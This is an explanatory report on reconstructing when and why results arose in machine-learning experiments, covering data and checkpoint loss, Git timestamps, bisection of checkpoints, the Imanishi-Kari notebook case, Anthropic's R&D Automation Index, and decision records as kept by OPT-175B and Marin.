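### Data, checkpoints and scores

It is easy to lose a dataset by saving an improved version over it. If Ruth removes faulty problems from a file called "train" and keeps the name, every run before and after her change will list "train" as its data. The settings will look identical even though the models learned from different examples.

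A hash of the file would reveal the change. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it will almost certainly differ if even one character does. If the tracker stores the hash with each run, the team can see which runs used the old data. But the team can't recover that data unless somebody kept a copy or a tool such as DVC stored it.

A team can use a checkpoint to test an old model again, but the file may not contain the settings or data that produced the model. Teams usually delete most of their checkpoints, and a team that keeps only its best models will find it hard to learn later what its failures had in common.

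Deleted checkpoints cause particular trouble when somebody changes the scorer, as Irene did. To compare old and new runs fairly, the team has to apply the same scorer to all of them, which requires either the original answers or the checkpoints to regenerate them. If the team kept only the scores, it would have to repeat the training.

Saving a model's answers takes far less storage than saving its checkpoints. A checkpoint of a model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so keeping one for each of 240 runs would take about 3.4 terabytes. The answers from the same runs, at 500 problems a run and 2,000 characters an answer, would take about 0.24 gigabytes. Many teams without enough storage for their checkpoints could still rescore old runs if they saved the answers at the time.

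Logs may also expire, because cloud services and computing clusters often delete old output automatically after a set period. A team may not notice until it needs the files. Sometimes a whole service closes. Idowu and colleagues included the online service Dot Science among the 17 experiment-management tools they compared in 2021. Three years later, Zhao and colleagues left it out of their study because it was no longer available. Teams that rely on a hosted tracker can reduce this risk by exporting their records periodically.

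### Reasons left in chat and meetings

Chat often contains the explanation that every other system lacks. Tomasz might have written to Ruth, "Wobbly at the end again, trying half." The message records what he saw, what he was trying and when, but not which run he meant or what he was halving. Ruth would have understood it that afternoon, but someone who finds it a year later has to guess both by matching its date against the tracker.

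The message may be hard to find. It contains neither "step size" nor "unstable", so a search for those words will miss it. It may be in a private conversation that only two people can open, or in the account of someone who has left, and some chat services delete or hide old messages. Zhao and colleagues faced a similar barrier and excluded the official Slack and Discord channels of the tools they studied, because the companies that run the tools generally keep that data private.

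Meetings usually leave even less of a record. If the three researchers discuss changing the data, decide against it and write nothing down, the only trace may be a calendar entry. The tracker has no record of the option they rejected because they never ran it.

*Procedural Knowledge Libraries* (Oderinwale, 2025) proposes software to reduce this loss. Each step of an analysis would carry labels for its purpose and outcome, such as "model training" and "failed to converge", and the record would keep abandoned attempts along with successful ones. The proposal has a prototype but has not been tested. The software would also depend partly on researchers labelling their own intentions, which they already tend to skip.

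### What outsiders can recover

People outside a project have even less to work with, since they usually see only the published results. Samuel and colleagues asked 15 experts what made other people's work hard to reproduce. Their answers included missing code, unexplained hyperparameters, no account of how researchers chose their data, and code changes that the paper did not mention. Even so, *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an attempt to replicate 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them.

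A published result may come with little information about how it was produced. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computing power to train the model, and as the model used more to work out each answer. The horizontal axes used a logarithmic scale but gave no amounts, and OpenAI did not publish the method.

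Other researchers tried to produce the same kind of improvement with their own methods. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model on 1,000 worked examples. They then controlled how long it reasoned, either by cutting it off or by inserting the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Making the model reason longer raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained its R1 model mainly by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked for it, a kind of detail that published results usually leave out.

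Both teams showed that more computing could improve answers, but neither could establish how OpenAI had made its graphs, because several methods can produce a rising curve. OpenAI may well have kept complete records and chosen not to release them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the records are withheld or missing.

Publishing the tracker's logs would help with this but leave some doubts. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that authors who use tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases decide what to log and which runs to share, and can alter the logs before sharing them. A team that made forty runs could publish an accurate log of the best one, and readers would have no way to learn about the other thirty-nine.

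## How can one work out afterwards when a key result arose?

Even when the records have gaps, a team can often date a result to within a few days by retesting old models and comparing the scores with whatever dated evidence survives. Finding out what caused the result is usually harder. A reconstruction can follow these steps:

1. Define the result precisely enough for a test to show whether a given model has it.
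2. Collect the dated evidence, noting who or what made each record and when.
3. Find the latest evidence that the result did not yet exist and the earliest evidence that it did.
4. Narrow the interval between them by retesting saved checkpoints.
5. State the answer, along with what remains uncertain.

### Defining the result

The colleague who asked Ruth, Tomasz and Irene when the improvement came could have meant either the rise in the recorded score or the improvement in the model itself. The two may have different dates, because Irene's change to the scorer raised the recorded score without making any model better. To date the model's improvement, the team has to mark every model's answers with the same scorer.

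The team also has to decide whether it wants to know when the result first occurred, when someone first noticed it, or when someone first verified it. Suppose a run that ends on a Monday produces a much better model, but nobody looks at the score until Thursday. Two weeks later, Irene repeats the run with a different seed and gets a similar score. A team looking for the cause needs Monday's date, because a change that somebody made on Tuesday can't have produced the result. A team explaining why it changed its plans needs Thursday's. People are probably most likely to remember Thursday, since nothing memorable happened on Monday.

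If the team dates the result to the first score in the tracker above some line, such as 52%, the date will often be too early, because with enough runs, a model that is no better than the others can cross the line by luck. The team should therefore test the model behind that score on new problems, or check that later runs stayed at the new level.

### Collecting the evidence

The team should start by copying everything, because resaving a file changes its date and some services delete old logs.

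Records made automatically at the time, such as a tracker's start times or a server's list of uploads, are usually the best evidence of a date, because nobody had to remember to make them. Notes that people wrote at the time, such as chat messages and notebook entries, are the next best. Later summaries, slides and interviews are the weakest, because they depend on memory or other records.

This order changes if the team wants to know why someone did something. Tomasz's message that training was "wobbly at the end again" is better evidence of his reasons than anything in the tracker.

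Two records that agree are more convincing than one only if they are independent. If a final report and a set of slides both date the improvement to day 24, the author may have copied the date from one to the other. Agreement between a tracker entry and the computing cluster's list of jobs is stronger evidence, because separate programs produced them.

The team can still use recollections to decide where to look. Ruth's memory of cleaning the data is a good reason to check the data file's history, even if she has the wrong week.

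### How far to trust a timestamp

Git stores two dates with every commit. The author date is when the programmer originally made the commit, and the committer date is when somebody created it in its present form. They are usually the same but can differ when programmers revise the commit history.

Suppose Ruth makes a commit on day 12. On day 20 she amends it, replacing it with a corrected version. By default, Git keeps day 12 as the author date and makes day 20 the committer date. Git's standard log displays only the author date, so a reader would see day 12 beside code that Ruth finished on day 20. The log can optionally display both dates, and a large difference between them is a sign that somebody rewrote the commit.

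Neither date proves when the programmer wrote the code. Git normally takes both from the computer's clock, which may be wrong. Users can also set either date by hand, which is useful when they import an old project from another system but makes backdating easy.

A commit's identifier can provide a better check, because changing either of the commit's dates also changes the identifier. If a tracker on another computer stored the identifier on day 20, the commit must have existed by then, whatever dates it carries. This assumes that the tracker's clock was right and that nobody altered its records. Tamper-evident logs can reduce the risk of alteration. Identifiers also help establish order, because each commit contains the identifier of the one before it and so must be the later of the two, even if their dates suggest otherwise.

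Dates on ordinary files are weaker evidence. A file's modification date shows only when somebody last saved it, and copying a checkpoint to a new disk may replace its date with the date of the copy. Time zones can also shift the recorded date, so a run that starts at 9 p.m. in New York will carry the next day's date on a server set to universal time.

### Bracketing the event

Once the evidence is in order, the team looks for the last point when the result was absent and the first when it was present. The result must have arisen between those two points.

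The fact that nobody mentioned a result is poor evidence that it hadn't happened yet. If an improvement doesn't come up in the team's chat before day 25, it may have come earlier without anyone noticing. A model from day 19 that scores 47% is much better evidence, because somebody tested it and didn't find the improvement.

In the invented project, the team first has to work out which version of the scorer produced each logged score. Git shows that Irene committed her change to the scorer on day 16, in the third week, though she remembered it as the fifth. The tracker did not store the scorer's version, and each researcher worked from a separate copy of the code, so Ruth and Tomasz may have started using the new scorer several days after Irene did. The team therefore can't date the improvement from the logged scores alone.

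When the team marks the first checkpoint's answers with the new scorer, its score rises from 41% to 46%, or from 205 correct answers to 230. The weights are the same, so all 5 points come from the change of scorer. The last checkpoint's 58% already comes from the new scorer. The recorded score therefore rose 17 points, 5 because the scorer changed and 12 because the models differ.

This split depends on which model the team rescores. Suppose the team also marks the last checkpoint's answers with the old scorer and gets 55%. The new scorer then adds only 3 points for that model, perhaps because training had taught it to use a format the old scorer accepted. Under the old scorer, the models would differ by 14 points. Both figures are valid, but the team should say which scorer it used.

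### Searching the checkpoints

The first of the 16 checkpoints now scores 46% and the last scores 58%. If the score rose in a single jump, the jump happened in one of the 15 gaps between checkpoints. The team can find that gap by bisection, which takes fewer tests than scoring every checkpoint. The team tests a checkpoint near the middle of the range. If the score is low, the jump came later, and if it is high, the jump had already happened. Each test cuts the range roughly in half.

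The team treats any score of 52% or more as high, since 52% is halfway between the two ends. The search goes as follows:

| Checkpoint tested | Score | Where the jump must lie | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47% | between 8 and 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 58% | between 8 and 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 57% | between 8 and 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 47% | between 9 and 10 | 1 |

Checkpoint 9 dates from day 19 and checkpoint 10 from day 22, so four evaluations have narrowed the search from 42 days to about three. Bisection saves more evaluations when there are more checkpoints to search. Ten evaluations are enough for up to 1,024 gaps between checkpoints.

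The team should check that the final difference is too large to be luck. If it treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 500 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points.

The 10-point difference is therefore about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise this large in a given gap less than once in a thousand times, and in at least one of the 15 gaps about 1% of the time.

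Both models answered the same 500 problems, so the team can compare them more precisely by counting the answers that changed. Suppose checkpoint 10 solves 90 problems that checkpoint 9 got wrong and fails 40 that checkpoint 9 got right. The net gain is still 50 problems, but the standard error falls to about 11 problems, or 2.2 points, because the difficulty of the problems affects both models and largely cancels out. The gain is then about 4.5 standard errors.

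Luck can also send the search in the wrong direction. A model with a true accuracy of 47% will occasionally score 52%, and the team would then look for the jump too early. If the true accuracies equal the scores in the table, the chance of at least one wrong turn in the four tests is about 4%. The team can reduce this risk by using more problems or also testing the neighbouring checkpoints.

### When bisection fails

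Bisection assumes that the score is low up to some point and high from then on. If the model had improved steadily from 46% to 58%, each gap would have contributed about 0.8 points. Bisection would still have ended at one gap, the one where the score crossed 52%, and the team might have mistaken it for the moment of discovery. They could have noticed the mistake by comparing the scores on either side, which would probably have differed by little more than chance.

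Bisection can miss a gain that later reverses. Suppose checkpoint 5 had scored 57%, and a faulty change then returned the score to 47%, where it stayed until checkpoint 10. Bisection would have produced the same table, because it never tests checkpoint 5. The team can say that a lasting improvement appeared between days 19 and 22, but it would need to test checkpoints 2 to 7 to find out whether this was the first improvement. This matters particularly for Ruth's account, since cleaner data could have raised the score in the second week before something else lowered it. With only 16 checkpoints, testing them all would be sensible unless each test takes a great deal of time or compute.

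The checkpoints also come from three people's overlapping work. If checkpoint 9 is Ruth's and checkpoint 10 is Tomasz's, the jump may reflect an older difference between their lines of work. The team should trace each checkpoint back to the run it started from before assuming that something changed between days 19 and 22. It may have to search each person's checkpoints separately, which would leave wider gaps between checkpoints.

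### From a date to a cause

Suppose these checks show that the jump is real. The Git history contains eleven commits between the two checkpoints, including Tomasz's change to the step size. The training data file was not under version control, but its modification date shows that somebody saved over it on day 20. Any one of these twelve changes, or any combination of them, might have caused the jump.

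All three memories were partly right. Tomasz's fourth week begins on day 22, at the very end of the interval. Ruth may be right about the data but wrong about the week, although the file's modification date can't show whether she had also cleaned it earlier. Irene was right that the scorer accounted for part of the rise.

To narrow down the cause, the team could first train a new model on the current data, using the code from just before the eleven commits. If the model scores about 57%, the change to the data is a likely explanation. If it scores about 47%, at least one of the commits probably mattered, and the team can search them with `git bisect`, which picks a commit in the middle for the user to mark as good or bad. Eleven commits would take at most four more training runs, or twelve with three seeds for each.

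The team can't make the opposite comparison, with the new code and the old data, unless it finds a copy of the old file. That comparison matters because the smaller steps and the clean data may help only in combination. In that case, undoing either change would lose all 10 points, and a researcher who tested only one would credit it with the whole gain.

A rerun can show that a change produces a gain, but it can't prove that the change produced the original gain, because the software, hardware or random choices may have differed. If the gain reappears with several seeds, the change becomes a much more credible explanation for the original result. If it doesn't, the original gain may have been luck, or the team may have failed to restore a condition that mattered.

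Outsiders are less likely to have what they need to rerun an experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. This is a small, selected group of systems, so the percentages may not apply to machine learning in general.

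The team could fairly report that a lasting improvement of about 10 points appeared between days 19 and 22, which retested checkpoints strongly support, and that another 5 points of the recorded rise came from the new scorer. The report could add that the cause of the improvement is unknown and that the leading candidates are the step size and the data. Someone who later finds a backup of the old data file would then know that it could help show whether the data caused the improvement.

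### Dating the notebooks in the Imanishi-Kari case

A long American dispute over scientific misconduct shows how hard it can be to date a record, even with the help of forensic examiners. In 1986, the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari published a paper with several co-authors, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in her laboratory, found records there that she could not reconcile with the paper.

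Congress held hearings on the paper in 1988 and 1989. The Office of Research Integrity at the US Department of Health and Human Services then reopened its investigation, according to the department's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996). In October 1994, the office charged Imanishi-Kari with deliberately falsifying and fabricating data and recommended barring her from federal research money for ten years.

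Part of the case depended on when she had produced her notebooks. Radiation counters printed their readings on strips of paper, which researchers attached to notebook pages. Examiners from the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, compared the ink, paper and type on her strips with those in other researchers' notebooks. They concluded that some of her strips did not come from the period when she said she had done the experiments. They also studied the faint impressions that writing on one sheet leaves on the sheet beneath, which can show the order in which somebody wrote the pages.

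This resembles dating a checkpoint by comparing it with others whose dates are known, and it has similar weaknesses. It depends on the other researchers having dated their own strips correctly, and on the examiners having enough strips from each period. If the examiners find no match from the year in question, the matching strip may be missing from their sample.

In June 1996, an appeals panel cleared Imanishi-Kari of all 19 charges, as Ehrlich notes in a critical letter, *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*. The office had to show that misconduct was more likely than not, and the panel decided that it had failed. The panel judged much of the office's evidence to be unreliable, inconsistent or based on unwarranted assumptions. It was also unpersuaded by a statistical argument that the pattern of digits in her handwritten counts suggested they were invented.

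Imanishi-Kari acknowledged that she had assembled parts of her notebooks from loose sheets after the experiments. That made the notebooks poor contemporaneous records, but a page assembled years later can still contain genuine readings. The office also needed evidence of fabrication, and the panel did not find enough.

The panel found many errors in the paper and did not endorse it. The argument over how to judge such cases continued after the ruling. Ehrlich objected to a panel of two government lawyers and one scientist, and Goodman's *HHS Panel Issues Proposals For Implementing Misconduct Report* describes scientific misconduct as front-page news again after the decision. If Imanishi-Kari had marked each page with the date she assembled it, investigators would have had one less thing to dispute. A machine-learning team that fills in missing notes afterwards can easily record both the date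 of the event and the date of writing.

### Rating past months at Anthropic

Some companies now try to reconstruct how their work has changed, as well as when a particular result arose. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of several measurements meant to show the public how quickly AI is developing inside such companies.

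The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes this as Claude "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

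Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. People wrote the Slack messages at the time of the work, but they wrote them to get the work done, not to record how much of it Claude was doing. Someone who writes "fixed the data loader" may not mention whether Claude found the fault, wrote the correction or did both.

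In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) describes a chart that begins in August 2025, but Anthropic selected the set of tasks behind the index in July 2026. Anthropic probably went back to old records to rate the earlier months, though it may have been making comparable ratings all along.

Rating all the months afterwards lets the company apply the same standard to each, much as using one scorer does for checkpoints. Monthly ratings made by staff at the time might have drifted as people got used to more capable models, so that work they called "led by Claude" in February would have seemed ordinary by August.

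However, a consistent scale doesn't correct for uneven records. If employees wrote less about Claude in February than in August, the rater would find less evidence of its work in February, and some of the measured rise would come from better documentation. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for this to explain entirely, but it could affect the measured size of the increase or the month in which it seems to begin.

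The choice of tasks could also affect the trend, because a set drawn in July 2026 reflects the work Anthropic was doing then. If its researchers spent a lot of time in February on a kind of task that Claude already handled well, but had stopped doing it by July, the July set would leave that task out and make Claude's earlier share look too small. The July set could also include new tasks that people began only because Claude could do them, and there may be no February work to rate for those. Anthropic could test how much this matters by drawing a second set of tasks from February's work and rating both sets for both months.

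Outside reviewers with access to the records can check some of this, though readers may not be able to see what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the related question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

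## What should a record of a decision contain, and does keeping one help?

The reconstruction of the invented project stalled on facts that somebody knew at the time, such as who overwrote the data file, why, and whether a copy of the old one existed. A few lines written that day would have preserved them. Software developers have a standard form for such notes, the architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011).

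### Nygard's format

Nygard was thinking of a newcomer who comes across a puzzling choice in an old project. Without knowing the reasons for it, the newcomer can only accept or change it blindly. Either may turn out fine, but a team that accepts too many decisions it doesn't understand becomes afraid to change anything, and a team that reverses them may break something they were meant to protect.

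Nygard proposed writing a text file of one or two pages for each important decision. Each file has a title, a neutral description of the circumstances, the decision itself (in sentences that begin "We will"), its status, such as proposed or accepted, and its consequences, including the bad ones. The team numbers the files and keeps them with the code. The files are short because, in his experience, nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date.

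*Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends that teams also list the serious alternatives with their pros and cons, note how confident they are in the decision, and mention any change in circumstances that should make them reconsider. The entry also suggests that short decision records could be useful outside software architecture.

Machine-learning decisions are usually bets on a measurable result, so a record of one needs somewhat different fields:

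- Date: when the team decided and, if different, when the author wrote the record.
- Author: who wrote it and who agreed.
- Question: what the team had to settle.
- Options: the serious alternatives, including changing nothing.
- Evidence then at hand: what the team knew that day, and nothing it learned later.
- Choice: what the team will do, and the main reason.
- Expected result: a number or range, on a named test with a named scorer.
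- Linked runs: the tracker's identifiers for the runs that led to the decision and those that will test it.
- What would reverse it: a result that would make the team change its mind.

Nygard's "consequences" are also expectations, but they don't have to include a number. A number is worth writing down because hindsight bias would make Ruth's memory of her prediction unreliable.

How much detail to include depends on who will read the record. Nygard suggests writing as if to a future developer. Marin, an open project that trains language models, asks contributors to give enough context for someone who has built such models and roughly knows how Marin works. Oderinwale counts a record of a procedure as complete if someone who knows about as much as the author could reconstruct the procedure as the author intended. Ruth therefore needs to identify the file but not explain what training data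 is.

### Why teams supersede records and don't edit them

If a team reverses a decision, it should write a new record and mark the old one as superseded, with a link to its replacement. *Architecture Decision Record* does not allow anyone to reopen or change a record once the team has accepted it. Later readers can then see what the team believed at each stage, as they could in a lab notebook, and how long each decision stayed in effect.

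Editing would hide this history. Suppose Ruth predicts a gain of 2 to 4 points, sees a gain of 10 and changes the prediction to "a large gain". She may only want to keep the page accurate, but a later reader will think she expected the result. Git would normally still have the earlier text, but the reader would look for it only if they suspected a change. Ruth can instead add the result as a separate, dated note.

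### Which decisions deserve a record

The invented team made 240 runs, and a page about each would be a waste of time. Three kinds of decision are worth recording:

- Decisions that are costly, such as one that commits a week of computing time.
- Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting checkpoints or saving over a dataset.
- Decisions that change how the team measures results, such as a new scorer or test set.

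Irene's change to the scorer deserves a record because it affected the meaning of every later score, even if it took only a few lines of code. Tomasz's choice to try half the usual step size in one run probably doesn't need a record, but it would if the team adopted the smaller step for everyone.

A decision not to do something can also be worth recording. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) describes a classification of software decisions that includes explicit bans, in which a team rules out a technology. A machine-learning team might rule out training on a dataset because it overlaps with the test set, and an experiment tracker would not record that choice.

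Some events need only an automatic log. When a machine fails and a program restarts the run from the last checkpoint, nobody has made a decision. A talk on sam.onl (2026) reports 419 failures in 54 days during the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. Automation handled 99% of the recoveries. But if engineers go back to a much earlier checkpoint and change a setting, they have made a decision, and an automatic log is not enough.

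### A record for the data change

In the invented project, Ruth saves a cleaned data file on day 20. On day 21, before any run on the new file has finished, the team agrees to use it for all further training. A record of that decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and status | Decision 7: train on the cleaned problems. Accepted. |
| Date | Day 21. Ruth saved the new file on day 20. |
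| Author | Ruth. Tomasz and Irene agreed. |
| Question | Should new runs use the cleaned training data? |
| Options | Keep the old data; remove the faulty problems; correct them by hand, which would take about four days. |
| Evidence then at hand | A checking program rejected the answers to 7% of the training problems. Ruth looked at 50 of these, and 43 really were wrong. |
| Choice | Remove all the rejected problems, because this is quick and loses little data. Keep the old file under a new name, and store the hashes of both files. |
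| Expected result | A gain of 2 to 4 points, from 47% to between 49% and 51%, on the 500-problem test with the scorer of day 16. |
| Linked runs | Before: the run that produced checkpoint 9. After: the first run on the new file, which started today. |
| What would reverse it | Three runs on the new file, with different seeds, that average 47% or less. |

Writing down the expected result also shows that the planned test is rather weak. A gain of 2 to 4 points means 10 to 20 more correct answers out of 500. If the standard error is about 2.2 points, as it was in the earlier comparison of checkpoints 9 and 10, a true gain of 3 points would show up as no gain or a loss about 9% of the time. Ruth therefore asks for three runs before reversing the decision. She could also increase the number of test problems to about 2,600, which would bring the standard error down to roughly 1 point.

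On day 22, checkpoint 10 scores 57%, a gain of 10 points. Ruth adds a note dated that day: "The gain is much larger than I expected. This run may also have used Tomasz's smaller step size, so I need to check before attributing the gain to the data."

### What the record would have saved

With this record, the team wouldn't have had to infer from a file's modification date that the data had changed. It would know who made the change, what she removed and why. The team could also easily correct Ruth's memory of cleaning the data in the second week, at least for this change. She might also have cleaned the file earlier, and a missing record would be good evidence against that only if the team reliably recorded every change.

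The old data file would probably be the most valuable thing saved. In the reconstruction, the team could test the new data with the old code but not the old data with the new code. With both files, it can get scores for all four combinations of data and code. It already has 47% for the old data with the old code and 57% for the new data with the new code. Running the other two combinations with three seeds each takes six runs, about a day's work at the project's usual pace.

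The team would still need those runs. The record gives the date the data changed, but the model may have improved on a different date, and the record doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the step size. Ruth may be surprised only because she underestimated the value of clean data, but her surprise gives the team a reason to look for another cause on day 22, when everyone still remembers what they changed.

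Even with the record, the team would have to work out which version of the scorer produced each old score, unless Irene had written a record on day 16 and the tracker had stored the scorer's version with every run.

### A weekly summary

Decision records preserve reasons, but a pile of them can go unread like any other log. A short weekly summary gives the current state of the project in one place. For the invented team's third week, Irene might write:

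> In week 3 (days 15 to 21), we made about 40 runs. Our best model scores 47%, against 41% at the start, but the new scorer gives the first checkpoint 46%, so we have little evidence that the model itself has improved. Ruth has removed faulty problems from the training data (decision 7) and expects this to add 2 to 4 points. Tomasz thinks the step size makes training unstable near the end and wants to halve it. We should test these two changes separately. Nobody has yet looked at which kinds of problem the model gets wrong.

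No single run or decision record would show how much of the recorded rise comes from the scorer, because seeing that requires comparing the start with the present. The team can also see from the summary that two changes are about to overlap.

A useful summary gives the best result and how the team measured it, what changed during the week, what failed, what the team now believes and what it doesn't know. It should link to the runs and decisions behind these statements so readers can check them. If Irene discovers in week 4 that an earlier summary contains a mistake, she should correct it in the week 4 summary and leave the earlier one unchanged.

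Six summaries would cover the whole project, and a new colleague could read them in half an hour. Reading the configurations and scores of all 240 runs would take 20 hours. But the summaries would reflect Irene's view of the project, including anything she had misunderstood.

### Meta's logbook for OPT-175B

Some teams have published the records they kept during large training projects. The best known is probably the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained from November 2021 to January 2022. Meta released its notes so that others could build on the work more easily and see how much computing and human effort it took, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

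*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures during the training run led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months and made the team take more than 100 machines out of service. The loss, a measure of the model's errors on its training text, also repeatedly shot up when it should have been falling. The team found it could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

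The team originally planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily. The published graph of the actual rate includes the unplanned changes, so anyone who repeated the run from the first configuration would follow a different schedule. The team also lowered the limit on the size of the gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point it switched to a simpler training method, saw progress stall and switched back. A paper that reported only the final settings would probably have left that attempt out.

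Meta's team kept a 114-page logbook, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes. The team already had automatic graphs of its runs. The course notes recommend at least a short written note for important runs, because graphs can't explain why somebody changed a setting, restarted a run or stopped one early.

Even so, some things remain unclear. Zhang and colleagues give an exact-looking minimum for manual restarts, but only an estimate, more than 70, for automatic ones. They inferred this from the difference between the number of machines removed and the number of manual restarts, so apparently they had no direct count. Some entries quoted in the course notes are also very terse. "We need to swap out 68" was presumably obvious to the engineer on the next shift, but an outsider can't tell from it what was wrong with machine 68.

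It is also hard to know which remedy worked. When the loss diverged, the team usually lowered the learning rate and restarted from a checkpoint chosen because certain measurements still looked healthy. Either step alone might have been enough. To find out, the team would have had to use 992 GPUs to restart from the same checkpoint without lowering the rate.

BigScience, an international research collaboration, kept a public diary called the chronicles while it trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in 2022. Slides on sam.onl describe a training run of three and a half months on 384 graphics processors, with frequent spikes in the loss. They also list an added normalisation step and the timing of checkpoints, presumably as remedies. Later engineers would need a dated diary to learn the order in which the team tried things and what it expected of each, because a line on a slide can't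 show this.

### Marin's public experiments

The OPT-175B logbook became public after training had finished, but Marin, which began at Stanford University, tries to publish its work as it happens. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call Marin an open lab that aims to share the whole process of building a model, including the code and data.

Before an experiment, Marin's researchers open an issue, a numbered public page on GitHub for describing and discussing a piece of work. Marin says its issues cover all of its experiments. Its rules include an "experiment" label for issues that test a hypothesis. GitHub dates each issue automatically, so readers don't have to rely on the researchers' memory of when they proposed an idea. Marin also publishes an index of open issues, which makes unfinished experiments easier to notice.

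The rules tell contributors to make minor edits directly to an issue's description. This keeps the page readable, but it differs from the practice of never changing an accepted decision record. GitHub normally stores earlier versions, so a reader can check the page's edit history to see whether a prediction came before the result.

In one line of Marin's work, a hypothesis failed in an informative way. The team was having trouble adapting its 8-billion-weight model to follow instructions and suspected that the learning rate was still too high at the end of training. It opened an issue to test lowering the rate further and over a longer period. The model became easier to adapt, but its training loss began to rise slowly, and nobody could explain why. The team tried resetting part of the training program's state and removing a penalty on large weights, but neither helped. A second experiment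 had the same problem. After adding detailed measurements, the team found that the model's final layer was growing out of control. A small extra penalty fixed this, and Marin later made it standard.

After training its 8B model, the Marin team wrote a retrospective that divides the run into five phases. The team acknowledges that it made decisions as new hardware, data and time became available, and didn't plan the phases in advance. The team also lists its mistakes, such as using an older model's position settings for the whole first phase.

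The retrospective states that it may contain minor inaccuracies, and it appears to contain some. Its overview of the second phase gives a 50% increase in batch size, the amount of text the program processes before each adjustment. But the detailed section gives a threefold increase, from about 4 million to 12 million tokens (pieces of text), which fits the other figures. One passage gives the length of the last phase as 1.34 trillion tokens, but the stated start and end points are 1.65 trillion apart. Readers can check such figures only because Marin also published other records.

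The team's explanation for leaving out some data has a similar weakness. The team rejected several sets of computer-generated mathematics problems for the third phase because it distrusted their repetitive style, a choice it now calls a mistake. Adding them in a later side experiment raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 50.9% to 61.1%. The explanation may well be accurate, but this version was written after the team knew the outcome.

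### What open projects publish in 2025 and 2026

Marin continued this approach with a larger model of 32 billion weights. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the project trained it entirely in the open, with just one person keeping the run going on most days. This kind of openness doesn't seem to require a very large staff, though the post doesn't measure how much time the documentation took.

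A public report by Marin explains one important change during that run. Smaller and larger trial models had trained smoothly, so the team had judged a stabilising technique called QK norm to be useful but unnecessary. After the loss began to spike, the team added the technique to the partly trained model and continued, planning to discard the attempt if this failed. The modified model caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens and ended slightly better. The report informally covers most of what belongs in a decision record, including a question, an earlier belief, a choice and a condition for reversal.

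Other projects concentrate on complete measurements. *rig training logs*, by honglu2875, contains the logs of 342 runs across twelve studies of small language models, with the loss and learning rate at every step. The documentation treats the hardware as part of each result and has a section on two runs missing from the dataset. Readers would need other evidence to learn why the developer chose these twelve studies.

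### Evidence that decision records help

Much of the support for decision records is testimony. Nygard reported in a post for Cognitect that six to ten developers had joined projects using the format, and all of them appreciated the context it gave. But the company had used the format for only about three months, which was too short to show whether the records would help someone years later, and there was no comparison group.

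Joe Runde and Michael Keeling describe why their IBM team tried the format while building what became the Watson Discovery Service. Runde spent his first two months going through requirements and chasing people by Slack, email and phone to find out what the team could build. Keeling recalls that colleagues made many design decisions in isolation. Their account is good testimony that teams lose time when the reasons for decisions are missing, but it doesn't measure how much of that time the records saved.

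Nogueira and colleagues summarise a study in which Ahmeti and colleagues surveyed developers at a company before and after it introduced decision records, and also interviewed them. Satisfaction improved significantly, and the team relied less on individual memory to pass on knowledge. However, a before-and-after survey can't rule out other causes. A team that has just agreed to take documentation seriously might feel better about it with almost any format.

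Nogueira and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, but on a narrower question. Two of them first rated five templates, and 33 software-engineering students then compared the top two, Nygard's and a more structured one called MADR. Nygard's template got the higher overall score. The score depended on how easily students could identify the parts of a record, how quickly and independently they could write one, how objective they found the template and whether they would recommend it. These are reasonable measures of convenience, but they don't show whether a reader could use the record six months later to find out why a decision was made.

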